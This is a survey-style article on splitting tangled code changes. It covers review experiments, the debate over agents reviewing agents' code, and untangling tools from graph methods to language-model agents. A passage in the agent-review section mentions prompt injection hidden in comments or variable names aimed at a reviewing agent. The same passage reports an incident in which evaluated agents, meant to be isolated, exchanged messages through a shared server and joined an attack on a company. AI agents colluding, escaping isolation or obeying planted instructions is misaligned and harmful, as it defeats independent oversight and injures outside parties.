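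The only significant difference between the groups was in false alarms, which were comments that reported a defect where the code was correct. One person in the combined group complained that only one class used a certain method, when other classes in the same family used it too. The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.36, which di Biase and colleagues class as medium. It is calculated by comparing each person in one group with each person in the other, which makes 14 × 14 = 196 pairs. The person with the combined pull request raised more false alarms in 78 pairs, the other person did in 8, and the rest were ties, which gives (78 − 8) / 196 = 0.36.

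Those pairs follow from six people in one group and one in the other each raising a single false alarm. If one of the six had not raised one, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.07. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts like these, gives about 0.08 even with all six.

The researchers also ran several tests without correcting for their number. The table alone has six, and if splitting had no effect on anything and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 26%. Correcting only for the three kinds of comment would lower the threshold to 0.017, so the p-value of 0.03 would no longer be significant. Di Biase and colleagues cite a statistician who considers such corrections harmful, and they think they ran too few tests to need one. Other researchers share that view. But Baum and colleagues, whose study also has Bacchelli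 as an author, corrected within each of their research questions, and their main result on size was still significant.

The other advantages are even less certain. Di Biase and colleagues list "more suggested improvements" among the effects of splitting, but a p-value of 0.4 doesn't support that. The median reviewer made one suggestion with the split version and none with the combined one, so a few reviewers who made many suggestions account for much of the gap. One of the researchers also classified comments as suggestions or false alarms, and there were so few false alarms that classifying a couple of comments differently would change the result.

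The screen recordings offer a plausible reason why splitting changes might really reduce false alarms. People with the split version more often opened related files to see where the changed code was used before commenting on it. In the combined group, half of the false alarms came from people who worked out what the change was for and then went straight to judging whether it was correct. A reviewer with one purpose in mind may have more attention left for the surrounding code. According to a questionnaire, both groups understood the purpose of the changes equally well, but the people with two pull requests thought their version was better structured. Some in the combined group asked for separate commits unprompted.

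The patch was also poorly suited to showing a large effect. It had only about 100 lines and two purposes, so people could take in the whole patch, and they finished in less than 15 minutes. An agent's patch with 21 hunks might have five purposes, and a reviewer would have much more sorting to do. It is reasonable to expect a bigger benefit from splitting a patch like that, but neither experiment tested it.

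Baum and colleagues also varied the order in which people saw the parts of the two large changes, either keeping related parts together or scattering them. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.26), and the researchers had calculated in advance that they needed at least 60 people to detect an effect. Twenty-six people called the badly ordered change more complicated, 13 said the same of the well-ordered one, and 11 were undecided. The results of all three experiments favoured keeping related edits together, but participants' opinions or answers improved more clearly than their success at finding bugs.

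### The total stays the same

Splitting a change leaves the same amount of code to read. If an agent delivers 1,200 lines, reviewing them takes three hours at Smart Bear's recommended speed, whether they arrive as one change or as six changes of 200 lines. But splitting lets the reviewer spread the work over several days or share it with colleagues, so nobody has to concentrate for three hours without a break. These are the advantages that the evidence on size supports. A reviewer who reads all six pieces one after another in the same afternoon may gain very little.

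Many small reviews can add work. Baum and Schneider warn that very small changes cause overhead and duplicated effort, because the reviewer has to refamiliarize themselves with the same code each time. They argue that a change should stay at its "smallest natural size", meaning it should be self-contained and at least compile. In the experiment by di Biase and colleagues, handling two pull requests instead of one did not measurably lengthen the review, but handling ten or twenty might. Waiting for each approval also adds delay, which matters most in a stack.

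Splitting saves reading time only when a reviewer can treat some of the pieces differently. In the example, the reviewer can search for the helper's old name, glance at h4 and h5, approve the version number immediately, and spend the remaining time on the timeout. People already try to do this with mixed changes. Baum and Schneider interviewed 24 software professionals from 19 companies, and one described developing a feeling for which files matter, but worried that an ignored file might contain something relevant. The reviewer no longer has to guess which parts matter if the author has separated the purposes honestly.

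### If nobody reads the code

All of this assumes that a person reviews the change. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Monperrus argues that people mostly shouldn't. In his view, agents can already do everything teams want from review, faster and more cheaply than people: look for defects, enforce style, explain the code to colleagues and record what changed. He thinks the usual compromise, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it, can't work. The person can't keep up with the agent, a queue builds up, and the person starts approving changes without proper scrutiny because the code looks right and the tests pass. He would have a second, independent agent review the first one's work, and involve people when the reviewing agent is unsure or when a change is risky, architecturally new or subject to regulation.

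Monperrus presents no new data. He supports the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code with a 2015 article about reviews at Microsoft, written long before coding agents existed. Much of his evidence of what agents can do is about fixing issues, which is a different task from judging someone else's fix, and the code-review systems he cites date from 2022 to 2024. Current agents are much more capable than those systems, so his case for agents' ability is probably stronger than his citations suggest.

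*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) provides better evidence of rubber-stamping. Russo analysed 33,596 agent pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in public projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. Only 39.7% received a review or comment from any account other than the author's, and 24.2% had a formal review. Of the merged pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. Among resolved pull requests in the same projects, 9.6% of those by agents and 2.9% of those by people were merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment.

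At 400 lines an hour, a person reads 40 lines in six minutes and 13 in two. Six minutes would be just about enough for many of the small pull requests of that period, but two would be too short for most. A quick merge doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the developer who started them, and that developer may have read everything beforehand. Project owners or members launched at least 43.8% of the agent pull requests in Russo's comparison, against 27.8% of the human ones, so many of these developers were probably merging work they had commissioned themselves. Bot comments also count as responses, which overstates human review, so the share that a second person read could be well below 39.7%.

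These figures support Monperrus's description of what is happening, but not his view that it is safe. Russo did not count the bugs introduced by the unreviewed pull requests, so nobody can tell whether reviews would have caught anything.

Reviewers mostly want to stay involved, under certain conditions. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Respondents did not reject a pull request merely because an AI had written it. They were willing to review it if its scope was limited, its author explained the reasons for it and had done more checking than the automatic tests, and a specific person would answer questions and maintain the code later. These are stated preferences, and Russo's records suggest that people often behave differently when there is a queue. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review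 conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. People who review agents' work therefore don't seem to approve it without scrutiny, although the analysis doesn't cover the many pull requests without a conversation.

Projects' written rules also support this. Rahman and colleagues cite a count by Hora and Robbes, who found policies on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, and 74% of those policies required human involvement. On accountability, Monperrus answers that ethical responsibility belongs in requirements and in monitoring after release, and that a named person can still approve regulated code. That may satisfy a company with a compliance department, but it's not much help to a volunteer who has to maintain whatever gets merged.

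The more serious problem is that one agent may not be an independent check on another. Monperrus concedes that two agents built on the same model may share blind spots, and that an attacker could hide instructions for the reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name, for which there is no complete defence. He proposes requiring agreement among several agents based on different models, and using specialised agents for security. These measures should help with honest mistakes, but they are less reassuring if agents can coordinate. Russo recalls a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation exchanged messages through a shared server, though they were supposed to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company. The incident shows that separate agents are not necessarily independent, although it did not involve code review and the evaluation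 ran with reduced safeguards.

Even if Monperrus is right about routine changes, his scheme works better when changes are split. Someone has to decide which changes are risky enough for a person to read, and that decision applies to a whole pull request. Suppose an agent updates a version number, renames forty calls and adds a rule for who may log in, all in one session. If each change has its own pull request, a reviewing agent can take the first two and a person can read the third. With a single pull request, either a person has to read all of it or the login rule gets no human review.

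## Grouping edits by program structure and editing history

A tool that splits a change has to work out which edits belong together. Before language models could read code well, most tools looked for connections in the program, such as one edit using a variable that another edit defines. Others used when the programmer made each edit. The best-known of these tools date from 2013 to 2022. Their accuracy figures are out of date, but the ways they fail still matter for any tool that relies on code structure.

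### Edits as a graph

Nearly all of these tools turn a change into a graph. Each node is an edit, which can be a hunk, a line or a single statement depending on the tool, and a link between two nodes means that the edits seem to belong together. In the simplest version, which Tao and Kim use, the tool makes one commit from each connected component, meaning a set of nodes linked directly or through other nodes.

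The six-hunk patch has three obvious links, from the fix to its constant and its test, and from the renamed helper to its caller:

```
h2 --- h1 --- h3        h4 --- h5        h6
```

These are the three intended commits. Although h2 and h3 aren't linked to each other, they end up together because both are linked to h1.

Now suppose the fix also adds a call to the renamed helper. Then h1 depends on h4, and this link merges five hunks into {h1, h2, h3, h4, h5}, leaving only h6 separate. The rename has to come first because the fix won't work until the helper has its new name, but it can still serve a different purpose. A programmer could commit the rename and then the fix. A tool that looks for connected components can't propose that split, since a single link merges two groups of any size.

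### Adding up weak evidence

A tool can reduce this risk by scoring each link and merging the edits with the highest scores first. Herzig and Zeller did this in the program they used to correct their bug counts. It breaks a Java commit into operations that each add or delete a method (a function that belongs to a class) or a call to one. A renamed method counts as one deletion and one addition. If the six-hunk patch were in Java, the constant in h2 and the version number in h6 would not be in the graph, since neither is a method or a call.

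For each pair of operations, the program combines several measures into one score:

| Measure | Evidence that two edits belong together |
|---|---|
| Distance within a file | Few lines lie between them |
| Distance between packages | Their files are in packages with similar names |
| Call graph | A short chain of method calls leads from one to the other |
| Change coupling | Earlier commits often changed both files together |
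| Data dependency | Both read or write the same variable |

The program starts with every operation in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the highest score. The score of groups X and Y is that of their most closely related pair:

Conf(X, Y) = the maximum of Conf(x, y) over all x in X and y in Y.

Herzig and Zeller chose the maximum because two groups can belong together even if most of their members have little in common. Later tools use the average of all pairs or the least related pair instead, and the choice matters. Suppose the scores in the example are 0.9 for h1–h2 and h4–h5, 0.8 for h1–h3, 0.6 for the unwanted link h1–h4, and 0 for all other pairs. After the tool has formed {h1, h2} and {h4, h5}, it should add h3 to the fix and then stop:

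| Rule | Score for adding h3 to {h1, h2} | Score for merging the fix with the rename | Cut-offs that give the intended split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest pair | 0.8 | 0.6 | Between 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Average of all pairs | 0.4 | 0.1 | Between 0.1 and 0.4 |
| Farthest pair | 0 | 0 | None |

The closest-pair rule tends to merge too much and the farthest-pair rule too little. With a cut-off of 0.5, none of the three rules produces the intended split, and nobody knows the right cut-off for a new commit in advance. Herzig and Zeller avoided choosing a cut-off by telling the program how many groups to make. That's reasonable when the commit message names two issues, but a message like "Fix timeout" doesn't indicate how many groups there should be.

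To test the program, they combined commits they had judged to be atomic, so they could compare its groups with the original commits. They chose commits from nearby packages, commits to files that often changed together, or consecutive commits by the same person. The program put 80% of the operations in the right group when two commits were combined, 66% with three and 58% with four. With two groups, random guessing would get about half of the operations right, because the scoring tries both ways of matching the groups to the originals and keeps the better one.

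### Definitions, uses and repeated edits

Tao and Kim wanted to help reviewers, who don't know beforehand how many purposes a change serves. Their program uses three rules to link changed lines of Java, then treats each connected component as a group.

The rule for dependencies uses program slicing, which finds the parts of a program that can affect a value at a given point. If one changed line can affect another, the rule links them. A separate rule puts all formatting changes in one group. To find these, the tool compares an ordinary diff with a diff of the code's grammatical structure. A line that differs only in the ordinary diff has changed only in layout.

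The remaining rule links edits that look alike. In one commit to a mathematics library, the developer added the same `.clone()` call to five `return` statements so that each returned a copy of an array, which protected the original from accidental changes. None of the five statements depends on another. The program links two edits of the same type if the changed text is at least 80% similar, and two new methods if their names are at least 60% similar.

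It matched the human judges exactly on 54 of 78 changes, with rates ranging from 53% in the mathematics library to 76% in Xerces, which processes XML files. An exact match is a strict standard, but the changes were mostly small and had few purposes.

Splitting would have been very useful in one of the successful cases. A developer had added missing parentheses around an "or" in a condition, which can reverse its outcome, but the commit message mentioned only synchronising with another branch. The program put this one-line fix in its own group, where a reviewer could hardly overlook it.

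The program's text comparison caused some of the failures. In one commit, a developer removed two unnecessary type conversions, `(long)` in one method and `(int)` in another. A person can easily see that these edits belong together, but the removed text differed too much to satisfy the similarity rule. In another commit, the developer deleted the optional keyword `this` in several places, and the program couldn't separate this cosmetic change from the substantive ones.

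At Microsoft, Barnett, Bird and colleagues, in *Helping developers help themselves* (2015), concentrated on definitions and uses. Their tool, ClusterChanges, links two hunks if any of these is true:

- Both are in the same method.
- One changes a definition and the other changes a use of it.
- Both change uses of something that the submitted files define, although nobody edited the definition.

The groups are again connected components. ClusterChanges keeps edits to the same method together because they are often related and reviewers rarely read them separately. It therefore cannot separate two purposes within a method. If the timeout fix and the updated call to the helper were in the same function, ClusterChanges would put the fix and the rename in the same group even if they had nothing else in common.

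Barnett and colleagues ran ClusterChanges on 1,000 randomly chosen changes that developers of Microsoft Office had submitted for review. When they ignored groups that lay entirely within one method, 45% of the changes had one group and nearly 42% had more than one. The 42% does not measure how many changes were tangled, because the tool also split some changes that had a single purpose. For example, when a developer adds the same log message to many methods, there may be no definition or use linking the edits.

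The researchers also showed the results to 20 of the developers who had written the changes, and 16 said the groups were independent of each other and complete. Their agreement is encouraging because they know best what they meant to do, but it is weaker evidence than if they had produced the same split independently. Microsoft's implementation was not public, so Freire (2016) had to build another one to replicate the study.

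### When the programmer made each edit

If a programmer reformats a line and later fixes a bug in it, the diff combines both edits into one changed line. In *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes*, Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues (2015) kept the editing history with a recorder that stored a copy of the edited method each time the programmer saved. They worked with Pharo, a programming language and environment in which it's hard to trace calls without running the program.

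Dias and his colleagues needed examples of correct groupings, so they asked seven developers to sort their own edits by task with each commit for four months. Five didn't have time to do it properly. The other two, one of whom was Dias, provided the remaining data, almost 25,000 edits in 417 groups.

The researchers calculated 13 features for each pair of edits and trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the probability that the pair belongs together. Nearly all the predictive power came from three features: the time between the two edits, the number of other edits in between, and whether both were in the same class. Shared variables, calls and test runs contributed surprisingly little. With only the top three features, the model classified about 95% of pairs correctly, compared with the roughly 80% that could be achieved by always predicting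 that a pair did not belong together. It found 82% of the pairs that did belong together.

Their tool, EpiceaUntangler, uses these probabilities to merge edits step by step into a tree (a dendrogram), with single edits at the tips and the least similar groups joining last. It then cuts the tree at the sharpest drop in similarity between one merge and the next, considering only merges that score below 0.25. This cut determines the final groups, so the tool doesn't need a preset number of them.

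Six other developers used it for two weeks in their normal work (the paper's abstract says seven). The tool proposed groups before each commit, and the developer moved any edits that were in the wrong group. The median share of correctly placed edits was 91%, but the mean was 75%, so the tool got most commits nearly right and a few badly wrong. Dias and colleagues looked at the worst cases and found no common cause.

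These figures may be too high, because the study counted a wrong group as correct if a tired developer accepted it without looking closely. Four of the six developers complained about the number of edits they had to check, including every intermediate version of a method, and one called it "a bit painful to check everything".

Timing works when people finish one task before starting another, but it is misleading when they switch back and forth. Developers' habits also differ, and accuracy on pairs of edits fell from 95% to about 88% when the researchers trained the model on one developer and tested it on the other. A coding agent's log also lists its edits in order, but a model trained on people's pauses might not work on an agent that makes twenty edits in a minute.

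### Names and learned similarity

Tools that rely on dependencies still need a way to recognise when an edit uses another edit's code for a different purpose, as in the h1–h4 case. *Flexeme* (Pârțachi, Dash and colleagues, 2020) suggests looking at names, because programmers tend to use different names for different tasks. Its example is a commit to a C# library for text-based user interfaces. The commit replaced fixed colours with a colour scheme and also changed the type used for characters on the screen. Dependencies link the two sets of edits, because both call methods of the same `Driver` object and several of the edits are in the same loop. The method names distinguish them, since the colour edits call `SetAttribute` and the character edits call `AddRune`.

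Flexeme starts from a program dependence graph, which has a node for each statement and links that show where a value passes from one statement to another or where a condition decides whether a statement runs. It overlays the graphs of the old and new code, so that deleted and added statements are in the same graph, and labels the links with the names that pass along them.

It then compares the surroundings of each pair of changed statements. In each round, it counts how often every label occurs in the two neighbourhoods, multiplies the two counts for each label, and adds up the products. If one neighbourhood has two "call" labels and one "condition" label, and the other has one of each, the score for the round is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. Before the next round, it replaces each node's label with the collection of its neighbours' labels, so later rounds compare larger patterns. The total is

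K = K₀ + K₁ + … + Kₙ,

where n is the number of relabelling rounds. Flexeme merges groups by the farthest-pair rule and stops when no two groups have a similarity of at least 0.5.

Pârțachi and colleagues tested it on nine C# projects, using 1,612 artificially mixed commits, most of which combined two original commits. Its median accuracy was 81%, compared with 67% for their version of the 2013 method and 13% for their version of ClusterChanges. Neither comparison is quite fair. They ran the 2013 method with the farthest-pair rule, although Herzig and Zeller had used the closest pair. They also counted the small groups within single methods that ClusterChanges is designed to ignore, and they acknowledge that ClusterChanges did much better at Microsoft.

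Flexeme had more trouble with commits that were already atomic, keeping only 63% of them in one piece. When it split one, it usually separated just a few statements, but a developer would still have to put those back.

A year later, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) presented *SmartCommit*, which combines many kinds of evidence in one graph of a Java change. *UTANGO* (Li, Wang and Nguyen, 2022) describes the graph's links as including "hard" links, "soft" links, and links for refactorings and cosmetic edits. A partitioning algorithm then divides the graph. Shen and colleagues report a median accuracy of 71–84% without help from the developer, who can correct the result afterwards.

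All of these methods except EpiceaUntangler depend on people to decide how to score a link. Li and colleagues had their tool, UTANGO, learn this from examples. A neural network turns each changed statement into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the words in the statement, its dependencies and the unchanged code around it. The similarity of two groups A and B is the average over all pairs:

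sim(A, B) = the sum of cos(a, b) over all a in A and b in B, divided by |A| × |B|.

Here cos(a, b) is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. UTANGO keeps merging the two most similar groups while their similarity is above a threshold, which it also learns. During training, it compares its groups with the correct ones under every possible numbering and calculates its error from the best match, because it doesn't matter whether the bug fix is group 1 or group 2. Finally, it looks for duplicated code whose edits are in different groups and moves edits to the group that contains most of the duplicates.

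Surrounding code helped. UTANGO was most accurate when it considered unchanged statements up to two links away, and less accurate when it used the whole graph as context.

Li and colleagues also noticed that Flexeme's accuracy measure counts unchanged statements, which are correct by default. They reported results both ways for the C# data:

| Method | Accuracy on all statements | Accuracy on changed statements only |
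|---|---|---|
| ClusterChanges, rebuilt | 13% | 8% |
| The 2013 method, rebuilt | 67% | 29% |
| The 2013 measures on Flexeme's graph | 83% | 35% |
| Flexeme | 81% | 33% |
| UTANGO | 89% | 45% |

The middle column is not a fair comparison, because the older methods' figures match those that Pârțachi and colleagues published for the full data, while UTANGO's come from the newest tenth of it. In the last column, UTANGO scored 44% on commits that mix two purposes. But a tool that left such a commit whole would score at least 50%, because the larger purpose has at least half of the changed statements. Either all five methods did worse than leaving the commits whole, or the researchers calculated the score differently from how they describe it. The ranking may still be right, but the percentages mean little by themselves.

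Counting perfect splits avoids some of this confusion. Of roughly 160 C# commits in the test, UTANGO split 19 without a mistake and Flexeme split 13. On Java commits, which combined up to 32 purposes each, UTANGO placed 34% of the changed statements correctly and SmartCommit placed 30%. Giving each file its own group scored 25%. SmartCommit's 30% is far below the 71–84% originally reported, so the two papers probably scored it very differently.

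Work on such graphs has continued alongside language models. *Detecting and Untangling Composite Commits via Attributed Graph Modeling* (2025), for example, combines the text of each statement with its dependencies.

### Where structure misleads

Grouping edits by dependencies misses those that have the same purpose but no connection in the code. In an example Li and colleagues give from JHotDraw, a Java drawing program, a developer fixed crashes by replacing `null` with an empty list in the definitions of three style sheet settings. The three lines are nearly identical, but none uses another. Tao and Kim's similarity rule and UTANGO's search for duplicated code are both meant to catch such cases.

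Another commit in the same project is a counterexample to these remedies. A developer added the same check, whether a figure is selectable, in two places. One check fixed a bug in dragging figures with the mouse, and the other fixed a bug in hovering over them. The commit message lists these as separate fixes. A similarity rule would merge them, although a team might well be happy with that result.

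Names can sometimes help separate dependent edits that serve different purposes. But if the timeout fix in h1 calls the renamed helper, it has to use the new name, so the fix and the rename share a name as well as a dependency. Someone who knows why the programmer made each edit can separate them easily. The reason may be in an issue report, a comment or the commit message, but the graphs described here leave out most of that information.

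Herzig and Zeller, Tao and Kim, and Shen and colleagues built tools for Java. ClusterChanges and Flexeme analyse C#, EpiceaUntangler records edits in Pharo, and the UTANGO research covers C# and Java. None of these tools could process the six-hunk patch as it stands, because the patch is in Python. Flexeme's method for overlaying two graphs works in any language once someone writes a program to extract the graphs. The 2013 method also needs code that compiles, which a half-finished change may not do.

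Many edits aren't code. The version number in h6 has no definition or use, and neither does a paragraph in a manual or a line in a settings file. In the example, h6 ends up alone, which happens to be correct. If the programmer had also documented the new time limit in the manual, that edit would have ended up alone too, although it belongs with the fix.

### Correcting a split by hand

No tool gets every split right, so somebody has to correct the result. The standard tool for choosing hunks by hand is `git add -p`, which works well for the six-hunk patch, where every hunk has one purpose.

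It works badly when a hunk serves two purposes. Suppose the programmer also renamed the variable `reply` to `response` on the line that h1 changes. The diff then has one old line and one new line, and choosing the new line takes both edits. To separate them, the programmer has to write a version in between, which may never have existed:

```python
reply = connect(address)                                     # original
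response = connect(address)                                  # after the rename
response = connect(address, timeout=config.TIMEOUT_SECONDS)  # after the fix
```

Git lets the programmer edit the hunk as text, but this is fiddly and easy to get wrong. Dias and colleagues mention two other weaknesses of choosing edits by line. A programmer can accidentally commit the beginning of a function without its end, and the edits appear in file order rather than the order the programmer made them.

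Yamashita, Hayashi and Saeki (2020), in *ChangeBeadsThreader*, built a tool that shows the edits by time as well as place. The user supplies a history of very small Java commits, and the tool proposes groups with a simplified version of EpiceaUntangler's method. It calculates the distance between two edits as

distance(c₁, c₂) = α₁M₁(c₁, c₂) + α₂M₂(c₁, c₂) + α₃M₃(c₁, c₂) + α₄M₄(c₁, c₂).

The four measures M are the number of seconds between two edits, the number of other edits between them, whether they are in the same class, and whether they are in the same method. The weights α determine how much each measure counts toward the distance between the two edits. Edits whose distance is below a threshold go into the same group.

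The tool then draws each edit as a coloured bead on a map, with time along one axis and location in the code along the other. In the researchers' example, a programmer adds two debugging lines that print a value, and immediately after adding the second, corrects the arguments of a function call. The tool groups the second debugging line with the correction because the two edits are close in time. The user notices the odd line in the group's diff, splits it off, finds the other debugging line next to it on the map, and merges the two. Yamashita and colleagues did not test with users whether the map makes this faster. SmartCommit also lets a developer move edits between groups, or adjust the threshold to get more or fewer groups.

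All of these tools show one diff at a time, so a user deciding whether a line belongs in the rename or the fix has to remember one commit while looking at the other. *D-Diff* (Muto, Ueno and Hayashi, 2026) shows both on the same screen in three columns: the file before the first commit, the file between the two commits, and the file after the second. The user can edit only the middle column, because changing it redistributes the edits between the commits without altering the final code. In the example above, the middle column would contain the line `response = connect(address)`. Buttons move a whole line or hunk from one commit to the other, and the user can type in the middle column to separate two purposes within a line.

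Eight computer science students tried D-Diff on pairs of real Java commits in which researchers had moved about 20% of the changed lines to the wrong commit. Each student repaired four pairs with D-Diff and four with Visual Studio Code, extended with a tool for rewriting Git history. The median time was 230 seconds with D-Diff and 530 seconds with Visual Studio Code. Every student was faster with D-Diff, and the p-value was 0.0078, the lowest this test can give with eight people. With Visual Studio Code, students switched between views an average of 18.6 times per task.

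D-Diff's speed advantage is probably real but smaller in practice. Most of the students had little experience rewriting Git history. Their time with the editor included recording the new commits, which D-Diff doesn't do. The researchers had also moved whole lines, and D-Diff's buttons are made to move them back.

There was no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.55), though eight people are too few to rule one out. Both tools gave poor results on most tasks in which a single line mixed two purposes. Muto and colleagues found that some students separated such lines correctly by typing in the middle column, while others hardly used it or used it wrongly. They concluded that noticing that a line had two purposes was a bigger problem than editing it.

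D-Diff also handles only two commits that change the same single file. Of the 536 pairs of commits the researchers searched for test cases, only 30 met that condition. The six-hunk patch wouldn't qualify because it changes five files.

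## Grouping edits by purpose with language models

A dependency graph doesn't record why a programmer made an edit, but a language model can often infer this from names, comments and the surrounding code. Untangling tools that use these models assign many more edits to the right group than graph tools do, and much of the improvement comes from the model itself rather than the elaborate procedures around it. However, nearly all the evidence comes from artificially mixed commits.

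### What a model can infer from a diff

In the harder version of the six-hunk patch, the timeout fix also calls the renamed helper. Suppose the helper's new name is `check_reply`. Then h1 and h4 look like this:

```diff
# h1
-    reply = connect(address)
+    reply = connect(address, timeout=config.TIMEOUT_SECONDS)
+    check_reply(reply)

# h4
-def do_reply(reply):
+def check_reply(reply):
```

A graph tool merges the fix with the rename because of that call. A model can instead describe the purpose of each hunk. Hunk h4 changes only a name and h5 updates a call to match, so both belong to the rename. Hunk h1 makes the program time out, h2 sets the time limit, and h3 tests the result. The call in h1 uses the new name only because the old one no longer exists. Grouping the hunks by purpose therefore gives the intended split, {h1, h2, h3}, {h4, h5}, {h6}.

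A model can also join edits that have no connection in the code, such as the timeout fix and a paragraph about it in the manual. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (Hou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the search engine Elasticsearch, where three edits to a test create, query and delete an index. Each edit is in a separate loop and writes out the index's name as text, so no variable links them.

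Hou and colleagues read 734 commits from two C# projects and found related edits with no data or control dependency between them in 71% of one project's commits and 62% of the other's. These figures may overstate the problem for graph tools, which can still join two such edits if both are linked to a third, as h2 and h3 are.

### Two agents and a reviewer

The tool that Hou and colleagues built, ColaUntangle, uses three agents. Here an agent is a language model with its own instructions and input, and it doesn't edit any files. The procedure has four steps:

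1. A program builds a dependency graph of the old and new code and extracts two smaller graphs. One contains only the changed statements, with a shortcut wherever a chain of dependencies connects two of them. The other contains the changed statements and their immediate neighbours.
2. The explicit agent receives the diff and the graph with shortcuts, and groups the edits by data and control dependencies. The implicit agent receives the diff and the graph with neighbours, and groups the edits by meaning, by similarity and by whether they merely change the layout. Both explain their choices.
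3. The reviewer agent combines the two groupings into one.
4. The explicit and implicit agents each accept the combined version or propose a different one, and the reviewer revises it. They stop when both accept, or after three rounds, when the reviewer decides.

The explicit and implicit agents initially disagreed on 49% of commits, but about three quarters of commits needed only one round of discussion.

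Hou and colleagues tested ColaUntangle on the C# and Java data from the earlier work on Flexeme and UTANGO, which consists of 1,612 and about 14,000 artificially mixed commits. They report improvements of 44% and 82% over HD-GNN, a graph-based neural network from 2024 and the best of the older tools. These are relative gains in the share of changed statements that a tool puts in the right group:

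| Method | C# | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one group | Not reported | 17% |
| UTANGO | 46% | 34% |
| HD-GNN | 50% | 38% |
| One prompt to DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 59% |
| The same prompt with "Let's think step by step" | 61% | 63% |
| ColaUntangle with DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 69% |

The plain prompt accounts for 10 of the 22 points gained on C# and 21 of the 31 gained on Java. The Java result is also more impressive because the Java commits combine up to 32 purposes, while the C# commits combine only two or three.

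Hou and colleagues removed parts of ColaUntangle one at a time to find out which mattered. Accuracy for both languages combined fell from 71% to 65% without the two graphs, and to 59% with a single model and no discussion. They attribute most of the benefit to the discussion. However, the discussion also gives the model several more attempts at the problem, and they did not test whether one agent would do as well if it could revise its answer as many times.

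The choice of model made little difference. Five models scored between 67% and 71%, and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o-mini did slightly better than GPT-4o. All five date from 2024 or 2025, so current models might well do better.

### Working out the intent of each fragment

*ATOMIZER* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of dependent edits with different aims. One edit removes `const` from the declaration of a variable, `pw`, to stop a compiler warning. The other replaces a mistaken call to `getspnam` with a call to `getpwnam`. Both edits involve `pw`, so a graph tool groups them.

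The tool Atomizer first cuts the diff into minimal change subgraphs. Each contains changed statements that depend on one another, plus the few unchanged statements a reader needs to understand them, such as a variable's declaration. For each subgraph, a language model describes what changed in the text, then how this affects the program, then why the developer wanted it. The model also chooses a category from a fixed list, such as bug fix, refactoring or test, and writes a one-line summary.

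A grouping agent then compares the subgraphs, one by one, with the existing groups in the same category. It either adds the subgraph to the group with the best-matching summary or starts a new group. A reviewing agent looks for the largest part of each group that a single purpose can explain. If any subgraphs don't fit that purpose, it rejects the group, and the grouping agent moves them elsewhere. This can happen up to three times. One round was enough for 85% of the C# commits, but two thirds of the commits with more than 16 purposes needed all three.

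As described, Atomizer would have trouble with the six-hunk patch because it builds subgraphs from code structure and never divides them later. A call to a function that another edit defines counts as a dependency, so in the harder version h1 and h4 would be in the same subgraph before the model had assessed their purposes. The two edits to `pw` seem to have the same problem, yet the paper shows Atomizer separating them, so the program may be more selective than its description. The categories cause a different problem for h3. It is a "test" and the fix is a "bug fix", so the grouping agent would not compare them, although most reviewers want them together.

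On the C# data, Atomizer put 57.0% of changed statements in the right group, compared with 50.5% for HD-GNN. On Java, it led by just over 5.5 percentage points. Its lead was wider on commits with a lot of code around them. From the smallest graphs to the largest, Atomizer's score fell from 59.6% to 57.6%, while HD-GNN's fell from 53.7% to 41.4%.

These scores can't show whether Atomizer is better or worse than ColaUntangle. With DeepSeek-V3, Atomizer scored 56.4% on C#, less than the 60% that Hou and colleagues got from the same model with one prompt. This is odd because Atomizer's procedure seems to help a lot. With GPT-4o, removing the subgraphs, the reasoning steps or the review lowered its accuracy to between 48% and 51%. Zhu and colleagues tested on the newest tenth of each project's commits, while Hou and colleagues describe no such restriction, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

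Atomizer's best evidence is a smaller test on real commits that expert developers had divided by hand:

| Method | C# | Java |
|---|---|---|
| UTANGO | 38.6% | 37.9% |
| HD-GNN | 43.4% | 48.9% |
| Atomizer | 61.6% | 64.7% |

On commits labelled by experts, Atomizer led HD-GNN by 18 points on C# and 16 on Java, much more than on the artificial commits. The expert-labelled commits came from research on hidden dependencies, which are relationships that are hard to see in the code, so the test may favour a tool that looks for meaning. Even so, it shows that Atomizer's advantage doesn't depend on artificial mixtures.

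### Detecting a mixture without splitting it

A simpler tool could warn programmers that a commit is mixed and let them split it themselves. Koh, Walkinshaw and Shin (2026), in *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits*, trained a model to report which of seven kinds of work a commit contains: features, fixes, refactoring, documentation, tests, build settings and settings for continuous integration (automatic building and testing). They wanted companies to be able to run the model on their own hardware and keep their code private, so they chose Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and ran on a single workstation graphics card.

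The researchers built 1,750 artificial commits, each with one to five purposes, by combining real single-purpose commits of different kinds from the same project. They used 1,400 for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a specific task) and kept 350 for testing. Their fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

They measured errors by Hamming loss, the share of the seven labels that the model gets wrong:

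loss = (labels missed + labels wrongly added) / 7.

If a commit contains a fix and a refactoring and the model labels it as a fix and documentation, two of the seven labels are wrong and the loss is 0.29. The average loss was 0.10 for the fine-tuned model, 0.16 for GPT-4.1, and 0.19 for Qwen without fine-tuning.

| Purposes in the commit | GPT-4.1 | Qwen | Qwen, fine-tuned | Possible sets of labels |
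|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 7 |
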